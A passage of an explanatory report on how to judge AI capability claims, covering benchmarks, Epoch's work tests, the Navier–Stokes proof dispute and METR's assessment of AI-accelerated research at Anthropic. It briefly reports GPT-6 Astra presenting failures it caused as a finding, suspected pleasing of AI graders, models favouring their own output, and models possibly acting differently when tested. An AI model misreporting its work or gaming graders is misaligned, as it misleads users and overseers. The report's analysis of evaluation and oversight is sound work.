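Developers can be selective without a leaderboard, by choosing which results to put in an announcement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 Astra are somewhat selected to favour it, although the other results are in the same post. A model's ranking can also depend on its settings. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an index that combines many tests. Mowshowitz adds that Fable leads only at its maximum effort setting,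 which costs much more. The two models tie at 62 when Fable runs one setting lower.

### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This makes the score depend less on any one faulty test but can hide differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, at its release, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering.

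Epoch has also tested models on work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

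Epoch graded the work against requirements that it would also apply to an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements, and that automating the task would be acceptable only at 100%. A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to automating the task, because it may have met the easier requirements. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

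In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with six models, including the two that then led the index. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows these results next to October's. The index scores for the older models come from Mantell and Stewart, and the score for Fable 5.2 comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2's index score.

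| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average on Epoch's work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |

Both developers' new models gained on the index, but only Anthropic's also improved on Epoch's tasks. One possible reason is that most benchmarks use problems with clear goals and easily checked answers, while Epoch's staff also judge whether a chart is readable or an experiment is worth running. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as excellent at very hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants, and suspects that it is good at pleasing AI graders. This is one writer's impression, but it is consistent with these results. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so any benchmark graded by a model may have the same bias.

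Chance could explain part of the gap. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to the next, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 15 points, which a 17-point lead would only just exceed.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task may also partly reflect which tasks Epoch kept. Before the October results came out, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can already do makes it more likely that they will fail every task that remains.

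Epoch is also a single employer with its own style and unusually research-heavy work. A different set of tasks gives the opposite ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers, in 11 fields such as law, finance and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they rated it as bad at software engineering. Their tasks don't represent the whole economy either, because they chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable.

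An MIT study described in Fortune (2026) covered a wider range of job tasks and set a lower standard for success. In late 2025, AI produced work usable without edits in about 65% of tasks. This figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch's 65%, which is a share of requirements, not of finished tasks. AI never met the study's highest standard, "superior" work, more than half the time.

### Whether the gains are real

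Faulty benchmarks can exaggerate what a model can do, but they don't show that progress has stopped. Hong and colleagues recount that when Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to hand over his job to AI, in February 2026, it failed every task. By November, the best model met about four-fifths of the requirements on Epoch's tasks. The two exercises used different tasks and grading, so they don't give an exact rate of improvement, but the direction is clear. Mollick (2026) noticed a similar change when using the models, and reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that their remaining weaknesses are harder to describe and no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts.

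A new test can show whether an old one overstated a model's skill. Epoch's researchers had models play *Slay the Spire*, a nearly ten-year-old strategy video game. They worried that the models had read a lot about it, so they also used the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report these shares of games won at the hardest setting.

| Player | Original game | Sequel |
|---|---|---|
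| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimate) | 85% | 95% |

The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so GPT-6 Astra's higher score in the sequel doesn't mean that it plays that game better. But it won a fifth as often as top players in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel. If its skill had come mainly from memorised advice about the original, it should have fallen further behind them in the sequel.

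Some abilities can also be checked without a benchmark. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not get it to do the same with Chrome. But the Firefox attacks could read files from a visitor's computer, so a lenient test cannot explain their success.

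Forecasts are another check, because people made them before the results were known. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. What they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

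Some of these predictions were about benchmark scores, which contamination or faulty tests could have inflated. Revenue is harder to inflate in that way because customers pay for work on their own tasks, though they can overestimate a product too. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

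While some forecasts were too cautious, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, as more data came in. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 months.

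## Developer claims about mathematics and about faster AI research

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. A claim that AI is speeding up a company's own research is much harder to check, because the company holds most of the evidence.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand unanswered questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Bloom replied that he listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Weil deleted the post, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025).

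The word "open" reflected what one person knew, much as the label "autistic" in the Kaggle photographs reflected which kind of website a picture came from. The trivial baseline for a claim to have solved an open problem is a literature search, which in this case explained the whole result. GPT-5 still found papers that a specialist had missed, which is a useful skill but a different one from proving something new.

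### What a proof checker certifies

Several AI-assisted proofs in 2026 came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, whoever wrote the proof. Lean can also list those assumptions, so a reader can quickly see whether the writer has assumed something that needed proof.

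The best-known example is the result in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f is any outside force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

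OpenAI's system proved that a fluid starting at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra then helped produce and check a Lean version of the proof in 17 hours. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Scientific American wrote that such a check "all but guarantees" correctness.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. For Navier–Stokes, the statement could easily be wrong. Anyone can write down a flow u that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for the f that makes both sides equal. This proves nothing interesting, because f usually becomes infinite too. It is much harder to find a flow in which the large terms cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. If the formal statement didn't require f to be smooth at the moment of blowup, Lean would also accept the easy version.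 A person therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which are much shorter than the proof.

A correct claim may still be narrower than its headline suggests. The Clay Institute's official description of the problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats in every direction. Under statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a flow can break down in those two settings. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which solved the official problem but left open what happens without a force. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down without a force. That proof, too, has a version that a computer can check. Terence Tao described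 it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

A proof can also pass Lean's check without people understanding it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had earlier proved that solutions of the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity) can blow up under a smooth outside force. Lean confirmed that proof on 22 August. Buckmaster said they then worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable, and was still unhappy with the write-up when they published it in September.

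These proofs avoid some of the faults of benchmark scores as evidence of what AI can do. An unsolved problem works somewhat like a blind test, since nobody has an answer to tune the system to. Failed attempts don't make a successful proof less true, whereas a high accuracy score is weaker evidence if it is the best of twenty. Failed attempts still matter for estimating how often a system succeeds. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and this announcement reports solutions to Navier–Stokes and to one version of the Euler problem.

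The Navier–Stokes proof shows what the model can do with a team directing it and far more computing power than a chatbot subscriber gets. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof at once, and the search took about 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

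### The dispute with Tristan Buckmaster

The two sides agree on how OpenAI's effort began. On 1 September OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set their new model to work on the open ones. OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had proved blowup for Euler, not for Navier–Stokes.

They disagree about whether OpenAI learned anything more than that. Scientific American explains that Buckmaster and Alpöge were building on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had seen that the outside force might make the equations break down. Buckmaster says almost nobody else was trying this approach, and that a model given only the problem would not find it within a few days. He and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Buckmaster says he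 asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. But he says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data, and that he isn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. It says it gave all four official statements to separate groups of agents, which would explain why some of them tried using an outside force. It also points out that its Euler proof, unlike theirs, has no outside force, and that the proofs differ significantly.

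OpenAI also says in its statement that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reports a firmer assurance that Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. The pair obtained their Euler result during that period, on 15 August, but wrote their earlier drafts before it. The two assurances are therefore compatible, and together they make it unlikely that the model had trained on the Euler proof itself.

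Outsiders can't settle the question, because they can't search the training data. Contamination in coding benchmarks is hard to check for the same reason. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which may have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. Using published work is normal in mathematics, but it affects how much of the idea we should credit to the AI. Even the rumour was useful, because it suggested that a famous problem could now be solved.

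The accounts also differ on how much people helped. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first described the proof as needing very little human input, and that details of a larger team effort came out only during their calls. OpenAI's published account does say that its staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. This help doesn't affect the proof's validity, but it makes the proof weaker evidence that the model could have found it alone.

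OpenAI says it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. Buckmaster says one proposal was for him to write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, who works for a competitor. He declined. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the pair were first to prove blowup for Euler with a force, and it does not intend to claim the prize. Both sides produced Lean proofs, which can be checked for correctness but do not show who had the idea. The Next Web notes that anyone can run the check on the files Buckmaster and Alpöge published.

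### METR's estimate for Anthropic

No tool can check a claim about the speed of research the way Lean checks a proof. The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

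Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It also reports that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the project. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) states that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

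The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores on this index rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

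The interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It excludes uncertainty from the choice of models and from assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well. Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgment, which also draws on evidence that METR could not publish.

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

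The result also depends on where the earlier period ends. When Anthropic analysed its index in April 2026, growth was 1.9 times as fast if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but about 4.3 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, a figure that relied on a very short period. METR had more recent models, including unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. An outsider with only the public models could reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

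The index also measures only some of what matters. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. When Epoch ran tests on its own staff's work, a gain on the public version of the index carried over for one developer's new model but not for the other's.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

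METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. But the 80% figure is subjective, and one researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

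Other figures for the effect of AI on Anthropic's research are much higher, partly because they measure different things. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this increase, Kwa (2026) of METR estimated that researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

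Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers might have to become much faster for progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. A simplified version of the argument goes like this:

- Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of it.
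- If compute keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for total progress to double, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' work.
- Researchers would then have to work 3² = 9 times as fast.

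Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find. This is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure. If the rate of discovery instead grew with the cube root of researchers' work, the same argument would require researchers to be 27 times as fast. METR also treats the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

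METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of progress in training methods, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration were also redacted. Readers can therefore check some of the reasoning behind the 1.9 figure, but almost none behind the 80% figure.

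Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, particularly for anyone who worries about a race between companies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal, and listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not discuss.

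Anthropic also withdrew a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed one possible conflict of interest. A member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### When a company's estimate may be too low

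Companies can also understate their own progress, as Anthropic may have done in its August 2026 risk report. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as about two than as below two.

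The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, so the public wording gave readers a firm answer that the evidence could not support. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed.

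A company has a reason to prefer a low estimate if a high one would bring new duties or closer regulation. That doesn't show that Anthropic chose its wording for this reason, and the private report said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of problems with the size and wording of a staff survey.

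The choice of earlier period also affects whether the threshold is met. Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate, while METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that was an unusually slow period for Anthropic, progress could be twice as fast as METR's baseline without being twice as fast as the policy's. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

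In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. The company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

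A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). AI could have become more useful in that month, or it could have sped up parts of the work without changing the overall trend. Still, his claim is hard to reconcile with an explanation that credited recent gains to computing power and organisation. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is more accurate because the index is internal.

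### Who may redact, edit or delay

METR's findings also depend on what a company lets it see and publish, and the terms have varied even between projects with Anthropic. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, Anthropic could edit the summary. Anthropic could have blocked publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

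Both companies have since announced broader arrangements. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to examiners who work inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

| Arrangement | Access | What the company may do before publication |
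|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 | The model, for 10 business days | Review and edit the summary |
| Review of the misalignment section | The internal risk report | Redact the review or block it |
| Assessment of faster research at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not block a report |
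| Four organisations at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope for each | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Wider access also helps because current models, unlike voice classifiers, may detect signs that they are being tested and behave differently.

A company can still influence a report that it can't block. METR published its assessment of faster AI research with the conclusions intact but without most of the best evidence. It was allowed to say when a finding depended on something redacted, so readers at least know where they have to trust METR. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A second assessor with access to the same private evidence could check METR's judgment without revealing the details to competitors, but would also need the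 company's permission.
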